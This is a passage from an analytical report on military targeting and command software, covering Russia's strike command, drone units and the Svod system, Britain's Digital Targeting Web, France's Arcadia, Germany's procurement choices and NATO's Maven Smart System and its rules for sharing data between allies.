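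The best evidence for central command comes from late 2022. From April to July, Russian missiles had hit scattered railways, depots, fuel stores and cities. General Sergei Surovikin then took command, and after October the electricity grid accounted for 70 per cent of the strike campaign. Russian forces also returned to the same targets more often, with less time between attacks. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans link the change to greater unity of command, and possibly to a new joint centre that coordinated strikes between Moscow and the forces in the field. They infer the centre's existence from Ukrainian accusations against Russian officers.

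The reform coincided with the arrival of Iran's cheap Shahed attack drones, which allowed Russia to strike on a scale it could not have afforded with cruise missiles. Each plan produced a longer attack, but gaps of four to eight days between later waves suggest that headquarters did not necessarily plan faster.

Nearer the front, the reconnaissance-fire complex recovered in a new form. The crew of a Z-16, a reconnaissance drone that can fly for four hours, would look for a Ukrainian gun and keep it in view. The crew then called in a Lancet, a loitering munition that can fly for about 40 minutes, and relayed its signal through the Z-16. If the Lancet missed, the Z-16 operator ordered another. LostArmour, a pro-Russian website that tracks Ukrainian losses, counted just over 1,800 Lancet strikes in 2024, about 1,300 of them against artillery. Units selected the videos behind these figures, so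 the figures are better evidence of what Russia targeted than of how often it succeeded.

### Svod and its failed predecessor

Russia has tried for two decades to connect sensors, commanders and weapons in a single automated system, similar in aim to the American CJADC2. It built the Unified Tactical-Level Control System, which reportedly featured in a large exercise in 2016 and went into production by 2018. In the field, its data links were unreliable, units integrated it unevenly and it performed poorly under electronic warfare. CSIS attributes the wider problem more to institutions than to technology. State research institutes were good at building missiles but slow at writing software, and they still gathered users' requirements with paper questionnaires.

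In August 2025 Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced another attempt, called Svod. C2COE's *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration* (2026), from a NATO-accredited centre that studies command and control, expands the name as Russian for "military data exchange system". Svod combines data from satellites, aerial reconnaissance and other sources for tactical commanders. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called Svod*, which cites an analysis in Forbes, reports that it should also help with rigid top-down command and a shortage of experienced junior officers. Russia therefore appears to hope, like the PLA, that such a system can remedy these weaknesses.

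The ministry planned field trials of Svod for autumn 2025 and wide distribution afterwards. CSIS could not establish whether Svod was a new design or a reworking of earlier projects. In March 2026 C2COE thought Svod could be in large-scale use within the year, but only if production, training and communications kept up. Neither account shows that most Russian units have a shared picture of the battlefield.

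Opinions also differ on how far Russia lags. In early 2025 Russian military scholars put their forces one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in command software, as Ukraine already had its Delta system. The GLOBSEC US Foundation judges that Russia has caught up with the other major powers by combining AI and drones with older weapons. This judgement covers military digitalisation as a whole, so it does not contradict the scholars' assessment.

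### The networks that soldiers built

While the official systems stalled, Russian soldiers found their own tools. They marked targets in AlpineQuest, a map app for hikers, and streamed drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers. Many also relied on satellite links that Moscow did not control. These tools were easy to use but insecure. In early 2025 a doctored version of AlpineQuest secretly copied soldiers' locations, contacts and files. The government banned Discord in 2024, which disrupted coordination at the front, but many units kept using it because they had nothing comparable.

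Developers outside the government also wrote new software. The most successful example is Glaz/Groza, whose creator remains unknown. Glaz runs on the drone's controller. When a Russian drone crew finds a Ukrainian mortar, the pilot places a crosshair on it in Glaz and marks it with one click. Glaz calculates the coordinates and sends them to a teammate's tablet, where Groza works out the range, direction and elevation for the gun. A fire direction officer passes these to the gun crew. After the first shell lands, the pilot marks the point of impact and Groza calculates the correction. According to CSIS, this cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes.

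Like Ukraine's Kropyva, Glaz/Groza bypasses distant headquarters. CSIS does not identify which officer approves the shot, but the speed suggests that authority for such targets is held well below army level. The Russian military has since added the software to courses at its artillery academy, which fits C2COE's view that Russia adopts lessons unevenly but can quickly expand whatever brings a large benefit.

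Drone units developed just as irregularly. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* describes crews who flew drones on top of their official duties as assault troops, medics or signallers. Volunteer organisations trained many of them, equipment varied between units, and some detachments operated outside the formal structure of the armed forces.

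Commanders have responded by dividing up the battlefield. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* (2026) describes how Russia's 2nd Combined Arms Army split its 32-kilometre front into 18 sectors in summer 2025. One set of crews attacked everything within five kilometres of the Ukrainian front line. Special forces, reconnaissance and artillery units attacked supply routes five to ten kilometres from the line, with an allowance of 560 drones a day, and the elite organisation Rubicon covered the area beyond. The larger Center grouping of forces then copied the scheme and had about 1,700 drone crews by autumn.

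That grouping also limited its crews to 4,000 small attack drones a day. At that rate, a headquarters that approved every flight would have had to make a decision every 22 seconds, day and night. Headquarters much more likely set the sectors, the priorities and the supply of drones, and crews or their immediate commanders chose the targets. If so, Russia's practice near the front combines central planning with delegated strikes, while its long-range missiles remain under hierarchical command.

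### Rubicon: an elite unit under central direction

Belousov created Rubicon in August 2024 to combine drone research, training and combat in one organisation. It gets equipment directly from manufacturers and develops its own tactics, which it teaches to ordinary units. Its crews concentrate on Ukrainian drone teams, radars, electronic warfare equipment and supply routes.

Rubicon has unusual freedom in how it fights, but the high command decides where it is sent. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) reports that in April 2025 six of Rubicon's eight combat detachments answered to Russia's six regional groupings, and two to the joint command under Gerasimov. This arrangement let the high command concentrate detachments where it wanted to advance. They helped retake the part of Russia's Kursk region that Ukraine had occupied, and later made it harder for Ukraine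 to supply its forces around Pokrovsk, but did not produce a breakthrough.

Rubicon's success led it to grow from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to roughly 5,000 a year later. A standard detachment grew from 149 posts to 474, including a 14-person battle command group, so it could work more independently. An elite unit can get around a slow hierarchy for a while, but it still draws its people from the same army. Rubicon lowered its recruitment standards and took drone crews from regular brigades, which probably weakened those brigades. Its former commander moved to a competing drone brigade and took about 600 people along.

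In a war, China may not delegate targeting decisions as Russia has. Russia delegated most where targets were numerous, close and cheap to attack. A war over Taiwan would involve more ships, air bases and satellites, targets that Russia also handles at higher levels of command. But if Chinese troops landed and had to fight through towns, their commanders would face the same pressure to let small units decide.

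### Oversight that protects the leadership

Both states supervise their commanders closely. In China, the commissar, the party committee and the discipline inspectors all have a say in an officer's career. In Russia, Rubicon has a deputy commander for political affairs who also represents counterintelligence from the FSB, the state security service. These officials can report a commander, stop a promotion or start an investigation. Their oversight is mainly meant to protect the leadership against disloyalty, corruption and false reports.

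AI can extend this kind of supervision. In one tender, the PLA sought software that would score people by the "dangerous websites" on which they had registered. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether it would monitor the PLA's own personnel or others. In Russia, Belousov ordered a central database of enemy losses to drones. Each pilot's video carries a personal identification number, which makes it harder to invent or inflate results. CSIS learned some of this from an official video of Belousov's visit to a command post, which was probably staged as propaganda, so the database may work less smoothly than his staff told him.

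Such a record could help protect civilians. If a pilot attacked a family car and reported it as a military vehicle, investigators could find the video and the pilot. But someone would first have to question the label, and the database exists to count enemy losses and train software. Ukraine's points scheme has a similar weakness, though foreign reporters there have been able to examine a disputed strike and publish their findings. Russian law, by contrast, punishes people who "discredit" the armed forces, and China also restricts criticism of its military.

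A cautious leadership may still restrain its forces. If Beijing feared a wider war, it could forbid a class of strikes and expect commanders to obey. But when the leadership wants the strikes, the same authority can increase the harm. Russia's campaign against Ukraine's electricity grid became more focused as command became more unified. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Gerasimov, the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu and two other commanders over attacks on the grid. Russia rejects the court's jurisdiction.

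Formal legal commitments do little to distinguish China and Russia from the other states. Both are parties to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, while the United States is not. Rubicon has a deputy commander for legal affairs, but the published structure does not list the duties, so that officer might review targets or might deal only with contracts and discipline.

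## Britain, France and Germany: national systems built to connect with allies

Britain, France and Germany expect to fight any large war alongside allies, but each wants to control its own targeting data and the rules that software applies to it. These aims are hard to combine, because a German battery can't get coordinates from a French system it can't connect to. The allies could all share one system, but someone would have to own it, and the three governments differ on whether the owner may be an American company. Britain has made Palantir a partner, France is building a competitor to the Maven Smart System (MSS), and Germany has excluded Palantir from the procurement for its defence cloud.

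### The case for national control

Allies disagree about whether to presume that a warehouse is civilian when its use is in doubt. A European commander therefore needs to know how the software treats such a warehouse, and the state needs to be able to change that setting without asking the supplier.

A state that owns all its data can still depend on a company to interpret it. The UK government's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), which sets out for industry what Britain wants to build, includes the principle of "semantic sovereignty", meaning that the state owns the *ontology*, the scheme of categories and relationships that software uses to organise data. An ontology might define what counts as a missile launcher and link each launcher to its unit and supply lorries. If a company owns that scheme, a competitor's software may be unable to interpret the data, which makes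 changing supplier slow and expensive.

Suppliers and their governments can also change the terms. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over how it could use Claude, and a foreign customer would have less leverage than the Pentagon. According to Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026), France's chief of defence staff said the country could not rely on either China or the United States for control of data. Ruitenberg's *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (2026) quotes General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, who asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly". In the same article, Justel said that NATO's version of MSS had different databases and functions from the American one and "certainly not the same performance". Justel was promoting a rival product, but if he is right, allies who buy American software may get a weaker version.

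National ownership does not make software more accurate. A French program can mistake a tractor for a tank as easily as an American one can. Owning the code helps a state only if it employs people who can change that code.

### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

Britain announced the Digital Targeting Web (DTW) in May 2025. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, describes it as a series of interconnected systems. They are meant to link sensors, "deciders" and "effectors" (weapons and other means, such as jamming).

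In one of POST's examples, a ground radar detects what may be a tank. The network alerts a commander that a reconnaissance drone is near enough to check. The drone confirms the tank's position, and the software matches the tank to the best weapon nearby, such as an armed drone or a gun. POST does not specify who approves that strike. In its other example, people at a headquarters confirm that drones are approaching a base before ordering a jet to shoot them down.

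In the Challenge Book, the software would also pick out possible targets from every available source, present them to staff automatically and help compare courses of action. It would translate between the labels that different sensors use, so that an analyst could match a satellite image to a radar track without reformatting either. Allies could work in the same digital environment, where the software would largely determine what each person or program may see based on role, time and mission.

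Britain also wants to pass targeting data directly to allied weapons. An ally's battery could then fire at something a British drone had found. The battery's commander would still need to know how carefully British staff had checked the target. The government asks for audit trails that nobody can alter, which would help an investigator find out how thorough that check was.

Each service is contributing its own projects. The Army's Project Asgard is a digital system meant to help soldiers find and attack targets at much greater distances. The Army took a prototype to Exercise Hedgehog in Estonia in 2025 and plans to keep upgrading the system after 2026. POST gives no figures for the prototype's speed or accuracy in the exercise. The Navy is building a Maritime Fighting Web to connect its ships and uncrewed craft, and the Air Force's Nexus sends information directly between aircraft and ground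 units.

### Who runs it and what it costs

The Cyber & Specialist Operations Command leads the DTW, and the National Armaments Director Group, the defence ministry's procurement arm, handles the technical side. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* (2025) warns that the command can coordinate the services but has limited power to compel them. Each service remains responsible for its own targeting, so the systems that the DTW is supposed to connect could stay separate. The Pentagon has had similar trouble with CJADC2.

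The government promised a basic version of the DTW by the end of 2026 and full capability by the end of 2027. Success will be difficult to judge because the DTW has no defined end state. Officials told companies that they wanted to increase the "scale, pace and precision" of targeting by 2030, but gave no figures. RUSI expects the real test to be Steadfast Defender, a large NATO exercise in 2027.

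In 2025 the British government announced £1 billion for the Digital Targeting Web (DTW), but the teams running it will have no dedicated budget until 2027. Until then, companies must work through existing defence contracts or invest their own time in the hope of being paid later. Large firms can afford this more easily than small ones. The DTW also depends on the Digital Backbone, a programme for shared networks and cloud services that is behind schedule. RUSI found that most of the necessary technology already existed in separate parts of the armed forces, but that the Ministry of Defence did not have a clear picture of its own systems.

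Britain has also turned to American software. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir on AI for planning and targeting, which could lead to work worth up to £750 million over five years. Palantir promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain. That December the ministry awarded the company a three-year contract worth about £240 million without a competition. None of these sums is the price of the Digital Targeting Web (DTW), which is supposed to use many suppliers.

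The partnership is compatible with semantic sovereignty if Britain can take its ontology to another supplier. The Challenge Book requires "sovereign control" and a modular design, but the contracts will determine whether the ministry can replace Palantir without rebuilding much of the system.

### "Automation by default, human by exception"

Tollast and colleagues found two of the programme's principles in slides from a March 2026 industry event: "automation by default, human by exception" and "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it".

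The first principle is harmless if it refers to copying coordinates between systems, but if it covers approving strikes, human judgement becomes the exception. Official policy suggests the narrower meaning, since POST describes the DTW as decision support for human operators and the government requires "meaningful human control" of AI-enabled systems. But the Challenge Book, which tells companies what to build, contains an awkward drafting mistake. It says humans must remain in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions", which, read literally, leaves the decisions to the machine. The intended meaning is probably the opposite, because human operators validate the AI's output in the accompanying example.

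Tollast and colleagues object more strongly to the second principle, which they think "fundamentally misunderstands the purpose of safeguards". A legal review or a security check adds a step, so it takes time even when software does part of it. They compare a safeguard that speeds up targeting to friction that speeds up a moving object. UK Defence Journal reported the criticism but did not print a reply from the ministry.

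The principle makes sense as advice on how to design checks. If an officer now has to telephone another headquarters to check the no-strike list, software that does the same check in a second will shorten the cycle without removing the safeguard. Rules that lawyers and commanders agree before a war can also prevent arguments during it. But the principle is a poor test of whether to keep a check, because a lawyer who stops a strike after noticing a family in the farmhouse has constrained the tempo and done the job properly.

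Some of the practitioners Tollast and colleagues interviewed doubted that such rigorous safeguards were necessary, because Britain's enemies do not feel bound by similar rules. But an enemy's violations do not release a state from its legal duties towards civilians. If many staff share this view, a principle that treats delay as a fault could encourage them to drop checks they already regard as a burden.

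Four technology companies, Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales, funded this research, though RUSI says it keeps its independence. The companies could benefit from the paper's call for closer integration between allies, but they have no obvious interest in its criticism of the two principles, which makes that criticism more credible. Tollast and Sylvia were among the experts who helped with POST's briefing, so it adds less independent support.

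### Ministers who approve single strikes

The DTW could also change what British ministers do in wartime. During the campaigns against terrorism, ministers, civil servants and senior commanders got used to being closely involved in sensitive operations that staff had planned over weeks or months. Tollast and colleagues argue that this cannot continue in a war with hundreds of strikes a day. Spending five minutes on each of 300 daily strikes would take a minister 25 hours.

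Authority for most strikes would therefore have to pass to mid-level or even junior commanders, especially for targets that appear during operations. Some of these commanders would kill civilians or provoke the enemy to escalate, and ministers would bear the political consequences of decisions they had not made. One official told the researchers that damage now appears on social media instantly and leads to demands that ministers explain it. Tollast and colleagues expect this pressure to make ministers accept less risk when the fighting requires them to delegate more.

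They see this mainly as a problem of habit, since existing procedures already allow delegation. If ministers remain reluctant, they could at least set more precise limits in advance. A minister might let brigade commanders approve strikes on missile launchers in open country up to a stated level of expected civilian harm, but keep the decision on any strike near a nuclear power station. Parliament could then hold the minister responsible for the limits and the commander for keeping to them.

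The DTW could also strengthen London's old habit of intervening, since a shared picture makes it easier to do so. Ministers and commanders would need to practise delegation in peacetime exercises, including some in which a delegated strike goes wrong.

### France's answer to Maven

France is developing its own command software, Arcadia, with Airbus and French companies such as Mistral AI, Safran.AI and Thales. Justel called it "our response to Maven". Arcadia builds on Artemis, a defence ministry project that began in 2022 and uses AI to process large amounts of military data.

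Arcadia's command posts connect to servers in the field that share data, instead of depending on a distant central cloud. If an enemy destroys one server or cuts its link, the others should continue to work. C4ISRNet's *France readies AI powered combat data management similar to US Maven* (2026) quotes Desmeulles, a French corps commander, calling this "a true distributed working capability". The description applies to the data and the staff work, not to who approves strikes.

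Justel also wants an open design, so that any manufacturer can connect its products and none owns the data. This would reduce dependence on a single supplier, which is a risk even when the supplier is French. He complained that for years France had given a system to one manufacturer and then had to do everything through that company.

The French Army has also developed Berthier, a language model for staff officers. Berthier summarises information, retrieves operational data and helps officers draft courses of action, while commanders make the decisions. It is closer to a planning assistant than to software that finds targets, although the options it drafts could influence what a commander considers. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026) lists other French projects that use models from Mistral to draft arms contracts, plan naval missions and direct a robotic unit called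 Pendragon.

France tested Arcadia in exercises in Romania and at home, then planned to connect it with allied systems at a NATO exercise in Poland in June 2026. The exercise had more than 4,000 participants from 46 nations (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2026). Neither France nor NATO appears to have published results for Arcadia or Berthier. A useful result would show whether an allied system received a target from Arcadia with its position, source and restrictions intact, though it would not show whether the target was correct.

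France showed Arcadia to the press in September 2026 and does not expect it to enter service before the end of 2027, according to *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* (Lausson, 2026). Justel said that several European countries were interested, and that some of them had chosen Maven only because they saw no alternative.

### What Germany has refused and what it has acquired

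Germany's armed forces, the Bundeswehr, have excluded Palantir from the procurement for their defence cloud. The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* attributes the decision to Berlin's reluctance to rely on an American company for its most sensitive military infrastructure while relations with Washington are uncertain, not to doubts about the software's performance. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, dismissed the German debate as "conversations about witchcraft" and argued that the software had proved itself in war.

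Germany is less concerned about suppliers from other European countries. Its domestic intelligence service chose software from the French company ChapsVision over Palantir's. France's domestic intelligence service made the same choice six months after renewing its contract with Palantir.

In September 2026 the Bundeswehr was reviewing offers from 30 companies for software that automatically evaluates battlefield data, and planned to introduce an alternative to Palantir in 2027, according to *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative* (2026). hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr will ukrainisches Führungssystem DELTA testen* (2026) reports that Germany also wants to develop Ukraine's Delta command system further with its Ukrainian partners and test it in the Bundeswehr. Unlike the new European systems, Delta has been tested in a large war, but Germany would have to adapt it to its own command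 structure and rules.

In November 2026 the German AI company Helsing gave the Bundeswehr's procurement office the source code of a mission operating system for combat aircraft, according to hartpunkt's *Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus* (2026). With the code, the Bundeswehr can inspect the software and, if the licence allows, hire someone else to change it. The Bundeswehr now also applies a modular, open architecture to its arms projects, according to hartpunkt's *MOSA* (2026). This should make individual components easier to replace.

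France and Germany have since agreed to examine a "European sovereign digital backbone" for data security, AI and cloud services. Their joint declaration names Arcadia and unspecified German systems as starting points, but the two governments have not promised to buy a common product. Germany therefore has at least three options for a targeting system: a commercial product, Delta, or something based on Arcadia. It has little time to compare them if it wants the software in service in 2027.

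### The price of independence

In RUSI's *European Digital Defence Priorities in an Uncertain World* (2025), Noah Sylvia compared digital programmes in Britain, France, Germany, Poland and Spain. He found that France had been the most successful at expanding its systems across the armed forces, partly because it accepted software with 70 to 80 per cent of the desired capability instead of waiting for the rest. France did this while favouring domestic suppliers, so that preference does not always cause delay, but it did make French systems harder to connect with those of allies.

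| | Britain | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Position on Palantir** | Partner of the defence ministry | Builds its own alternative | Excludes it from the defence cloud procurement |
| **Targeting software** | DTW, a set of connected systems | Arcadia | Not yet chosen |
| **Planned date** | Full capability by the end of 2027 | End of 2027 at the earliest | 2027 |
| **Main weakness in the 2025 comparison** | Poor integration and unclear requirements | Difficulty connecting with allies | Bureaucracy, risk aversion and a lack of digital skills |

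The best argument for buying an American system is that it is available now, while a state that waits for its own may have to fight without one if war comes first. US forces already use MSS in combat, and NATO staff began training on the alliance's version in August 2025. A senior NATO commander said there was no real European alternative.

Building separate systems also takes more staff with digital skills. All five countries were short of these skills, and their armed forces struggled to compete with private-sector pay. Each new system also needs connections to the others. If ten allies linked their systems in pairs, they would maintain 45 connections, whereas a common standard would require each ally to adapt its system only once. In practice, Sylvia found that cooperation between NATO members depended on "a patchwork of integration platforms, APIs, and duct tape" (APIs are interfaces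 that let programs exchange data). Tollast and colleagues warn that poor connections could lead two allies to strike the same target with scarce munitions, or one system to approve a target that another had flagged as a risk to civilians.

A state that buys everything abroad avoids some of these costs but still depends on foreign suppliers. Poland has invested heavily in command systems and air defence, and relies heavily on American technology. Sylvia doubts that other countries could meet France's standard of sovereignty, and recommends that each work out what it needs to control and whether it can afford to.

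For most states, that probably means controlling the data, the ontology and the targeting rules, and buying replaceable applications. Britain's written policy follows this approach, but the government has also awarded one supplier a large contract without a competition. A practical test would be to move a working set of targets from Palantir's software to a competitor's during an exercise and measure how long it takes and what is lost.

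## Can allies share one targeting system?

Allies that want to share targets can all use one platform, or they can keep their own systems and agree on standards for exchanging data. One platform gives every headquarters the same picture and saves the work of connecting each system to all the others. With separate systems, each state decides what leaves its network, how software interprets it and when to stop sending it. NATO has bought a version of the Maven Smart System (MSS) for its own headquarters and is also developing ways to connect the systems its 32 members already use.

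### Technology, procedures and law

Interoperability, the ability of forces to work together, requires all three to match. The technical problems are the most familiar. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) mentions secure radios that cannot communicate with foreign models and fuel nozzles that do not fit foreign tanks. Data has the same problem. In May 2026, British and French soldiers exercising in Estonia used military phones that showed only their own country's positions. They also could not see data from an Estonian radar scanning for hostile drones, so they could not easily work out who was best placed to bring one down. ABC News' *For NATO's new data sharing system the biggest hurdle is politics* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the same situation across the alliance.

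Identical equipment does not help allies if their procedures keep their data separate. Major Ben Schiff of the US Army described an exercise in which American soldiers photographed their digital maps and posted the pictures in a group chat to show where they were. Italian forces had the same phones and software as the Americans, but the two armies did not share their data, so their systems could not communicate. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future capabilities, considers allies interoperable only if the receiving side can understand the data, trust it and act on it.

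Law can stop allies from sharing data even when sharing would otherwise be easy. When Germany sent Tornado reconnaissance jets to Afghanistan in 2007, it could pass their images to the NATO force there. But its parliament's mandate restricted what it could give the separate American-led counter-terrorism operation there. Lieutenant General Andrus Merilo, commander of the Estonian Defence Forces, thinks such limits are now the main obstacle. In Hürriyet Daily News' *NATO's data-sharing system faces political hurdle*, he says allies could manage the technical side but "always crash into the issue of national rules".

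### NATO's version of Maven

NATO's communications agency (NCIA) completed its purchase of the Maven Smart System (MSS) from Palantir on 25 March 2025, according to its *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). It bought the system for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations from SHAPE, its headquarters in Belgium. The procurement took only six months, and no other supplier competed. Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* quotes a SHAPE representative who said that Maven was already "active and proven" in nine member states.

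SHAPE's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the system reached that status on 22 June 2026. The communications agency confirmed that it met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements, and a separate board cleared it for NATO's classified network. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* still described the capability as "initial" in November, but SHAPE's account rests on a formal letter from the agency that delivered the system.

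All 32 NATO members have access to the system, and anyone in Allied Command Operations can use it. It has more than 10,000 users, according to AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who leads the project, told Forces News that senior commanders supported it but some of his peers preferred to "stick with the PowerPoint".

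The published tests provide little evidence on whether one ally's sensor can pass a target to another ally's gun. In Steadfast Deterrence 2026, the exercise SHAPE cites, staff tested how the software scripted events and generated the opposing force's responses. Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) describes similar work at NATO's training centres, where MSS drafts storylines that planners then edit. These tasks are useful to a headquarters, but they do not involve sharing secret targets during a war. In June 2026 David said his team was "moving out to connect" a multinational chain from sensor to weapon, which suggests the chain did not yet exist. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* reports that the team had connected 15 systems to MSS by then.

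Much of the data has to come from member states. NATO has its own intelligence units, including a Centralised Targeting Capacity at RAF Molesworth in England that produces target files, but it also draws on members' intelligence services. Members can also develop targets themselves or assess the damage after a strike. Members keep control of their cyber weapons even during a NATO operation, so NATO staff may know little about how such a weapon works when they plan its use.

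David says NATO has "full sovereignty" over the system because it owns the data, keeps it on its own servers and controls software updates. Palantir's Fiona Bradley told AFCEA that the alliance owns the software too. If so, the American government could not simply switch off NATO's MSS, though NATO would still depend on Palantir's engineers to develop it. Ownership by NATO also differs from ownership by a member state. Once France releases an image to the alliance, NATO staff write the rules for using it in MSS, although they are supposed to follow any limits France set. That difference may help explain why David's assurances have not ended the argument. AFCEA reports that the Dutch House of Representatives has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years.

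### Who approves an allied strike

When allies share a targeting platform, a strike under NATO command still needs approval from both the alliance commander with target engagement authority and the state that supplies the aircraft or battery.

According to NATO, the national check lets each government set its own limit on expected civilian harm, in line with its policy and its reading of the law. The government sends this limit to its national approval authority, a representative at SHAPE or the task force's headquarters who has legal, policy and targeting advisers. The representative can clear strikes within the limit but must refer any others to the capital. A government can also declare a target sensitive when NATO does not, and should warn the alliance early because a review at home takes time.

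Suppose the task force commander may accept up to eight expected civilian deaths in a strike on a missile launcher, while the Dutch government allows its representative to accept three. Staff estimate that the strike would kill five. Dutch jets are closest, but their crews must wait for a decision from The Hague, and the launcher may leave before then. A more distant American aircraft may need no further approval. If MSS ranked aircraft by how soon they could strike, including national approval times, it would tend to rank aircraft from the ally with the loosest limits first. Staff would need to notice this, because repeatedly choosing the aircraft that could strike soonest could gradually shift the strikes most dangerous to civilians to the least restrictive ally.

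States can also act outside the alliance's process. During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, the US planned missions by its stealth aircraft and cruise missiles separately from the strikes it shared with allies. Tollast and colleagues recall that the allies also argued at length over whether to bomb Serbian infrastructure or concentrate on Serbian forces. A common map of the targets would not have settled that argument.

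### Connecting separate systems

The main alternative to a common platform is *Federated Mission Networking*, a set of standards and procedures for connecting national networks. Each state keeps its own network and software but follows the shared standards so that allies can connect "from Day 1 of a mission", in Allied Command Transformation's words. It grew out of the war in Afghanistan, where national contingents had trouble exchanging data. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who heads AI for NATO's Maven project, told AFCEA that after a decade the effort was still making "incremental, really hard progress". Lubecke was promoting a faster method, but the example of the phones in Estonia supports the criticism.

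Standards specify what a message contains, such as how to record an object's type, position and time of detection, so that each ally's system can translate its own data into the shared form and back. Link 16, a radio network that NATO forces use to exchange tactical data, is one established example. Other standards cover permissions, including one for writing a label that states who may see an item and one for attaching the label to the item. According to Rozouvan in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, NATO's MSS complies with both. In principle, it can therefore exchange labelled data with national systems that also follow them.

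Allies may need to share very little to fire artillery at targets found by each other's observers. Under the Artillery Systems Cooperation Activities arrangement, interfaces translate requests for fire between national systems. A German observer can enter a request in Germany's ADLER system, and an American battery can receive it in its AFATDS system. Neither army has to adopt the other's software or open its intelligence database. The battery's commander can still refuse the mission, but may know little about how the observer identified the target, because the message carries only what the battery needs to fire.

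Allies test the connections between their systems at the annual CWIX event. In 2026, participants tested more than 600 capabilities and ran over 30,000 tests, according to JFTC's *CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers*. These totals show how much there is to connect, but a success rate would better show how well the connections work.

Ukraine's Delta is good evidence that a national system can connect to allied ones. In its first three years at an annual allied exercise, Ukraine's team tested only one standard, according to Allied Command Transformation. The team wanted to solve technical problems before more Western weapons arrived. In 2023 Delta exchanged data over Link 16 and connected to 15 systems from ten countries, including three developed by NATO, according to Militarnyi's *Delta system has proven its compatibility with Link 16*. At a naval exercise in Portugal in 2025, a multinational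 team used Delta to coordinate more than 100 unmanned craft and vehicles, according to *Ukrainian combat system DELTA became primary command platform*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. NATO told Janes that it had not adopted Delta but could use it to plan joint operations. Delta's results with allies come from exercises, and connecting to a system does not give either side the right to see everything in it.

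Delta also inspired the Data Backbone, which engineers at a US Army laboratory in Wiesbaden, Germany, built to carry data from NATO's borders to headquarters across Europe. The US maintains the code, but it is open source, so allies can contribute fixes. Every NATO member has agreed to support the project, and engineers have tested it in controlled settings in Romania and Britain.

A more ambitious project, Next Generation Targeting, would connect national systems and help commanders choose among targets. Allied Command Transformation wants it to reduce 10,000 potential targets to a ranked list of 1,000 and more than halve the time from information to decision. The command scheduled tests for June, September and October 2026. There is demand for more capacity, and JAPCC's *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, whose author works for the software company Oracle, argues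 that NATO cannot yet strike hundreds of targets a day.

Next Generation Targeting would also feed rules of engagement and "legal thresholds" into the software, which is difficult when allies disagree about the law. The US rejects NATO's presumption that a warehouse is civilian when its status is in doubt, and in 2021 it reserved the right to follow its own doctrine in NATO targeting. A single threshold would impose one state's interpretation on the others, so the software would need separate rules for each ally and would have to apply those of the ally carrying out the strike. In practice the two approaches may converge, with MSS in NATO's headquarters and standards that connect it to national systems below.

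### How a secret reaches an ally

Even two perfectly connected systems cannot exchange data that one side is not allowed to release. Suppose an American satellite photographs a missile launcher in eastern Europe, and the nearest battery that could hit it is Polish. The analyst who receives the image gives it a classification and a marking that shows which countries may see it. If the marking excludes foreigners, the Polish battery cannot receive the image until someone changes the marking.

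Under American rules, trained disclosure officials may release particular kinds of information to particular countries. One of them checks whether Poland qualifies and whether the image would reveal too much about the satellite. The official often approves a compromise, such as a less detailed picture or only the launcher's coordinates and the time of detection. The Polish unit then receives a version marked for Poland. Under the usual terms of intelligence sharing, Poland may not pass it to Lithuania without American permission.

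The compromise protects the satellite, but the Polish commander still has to verify the target, which is harder with only a set of coordinates. The commander can send a Polish drone to look, ask the Americans how confident they are, or decline to fire.

Software can shorten the administrative part of sharing material with allies. CSIS, which reviewed unpublished Palantir documents, describes a portal in MSS that tracks disclosure policy, processes requests and automatically sends releasable material to partners. A language model helps staff search the policies. Software can also enforce limits on how material is used after release. Lubecke gives the example of an image that a member state has marked "not for targeting". MSS can attach that limit to the image and keep it out of targeting work. Someone who emailed the image would have to trust every recipient to remember the limit.

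The software enforces whatever label an official chooses, so it will hide a harmless image from allies if the official marks it too strictly. A label also cannot stop an analyst who has seen an image from remembering what was in it.

States can avoid much of this process if they declassify the data. Schiff told the Associated Press that Ukraine declassified information about Russian positions, which allowed it to share that information widely. He recalled a day when an unusually high number of Russian missiles got through. Using the data in Delta, engineers discovered in less than an hour that the missiles were diving from a different altitude, and Ukraine moved its air defences in response.

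NATO members have been more reluctant to share data. The Data Backbone carries only unclassified data, and Colonel Teddy Kleisner of the US Army said it can take weeks to decide what to declassify. Britain is helping to develop the system but told the Associated Press that it would not declassify sensitive information just to share it on the network. Noah Sylvia of RUSI doubts that the network can do much in an operation unless allies release more data. Britain's caution is reasonable for a report that could expose an agent, but it is harder to justify for a tank's position, which may be out of date within the hour.

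### One building with two labels

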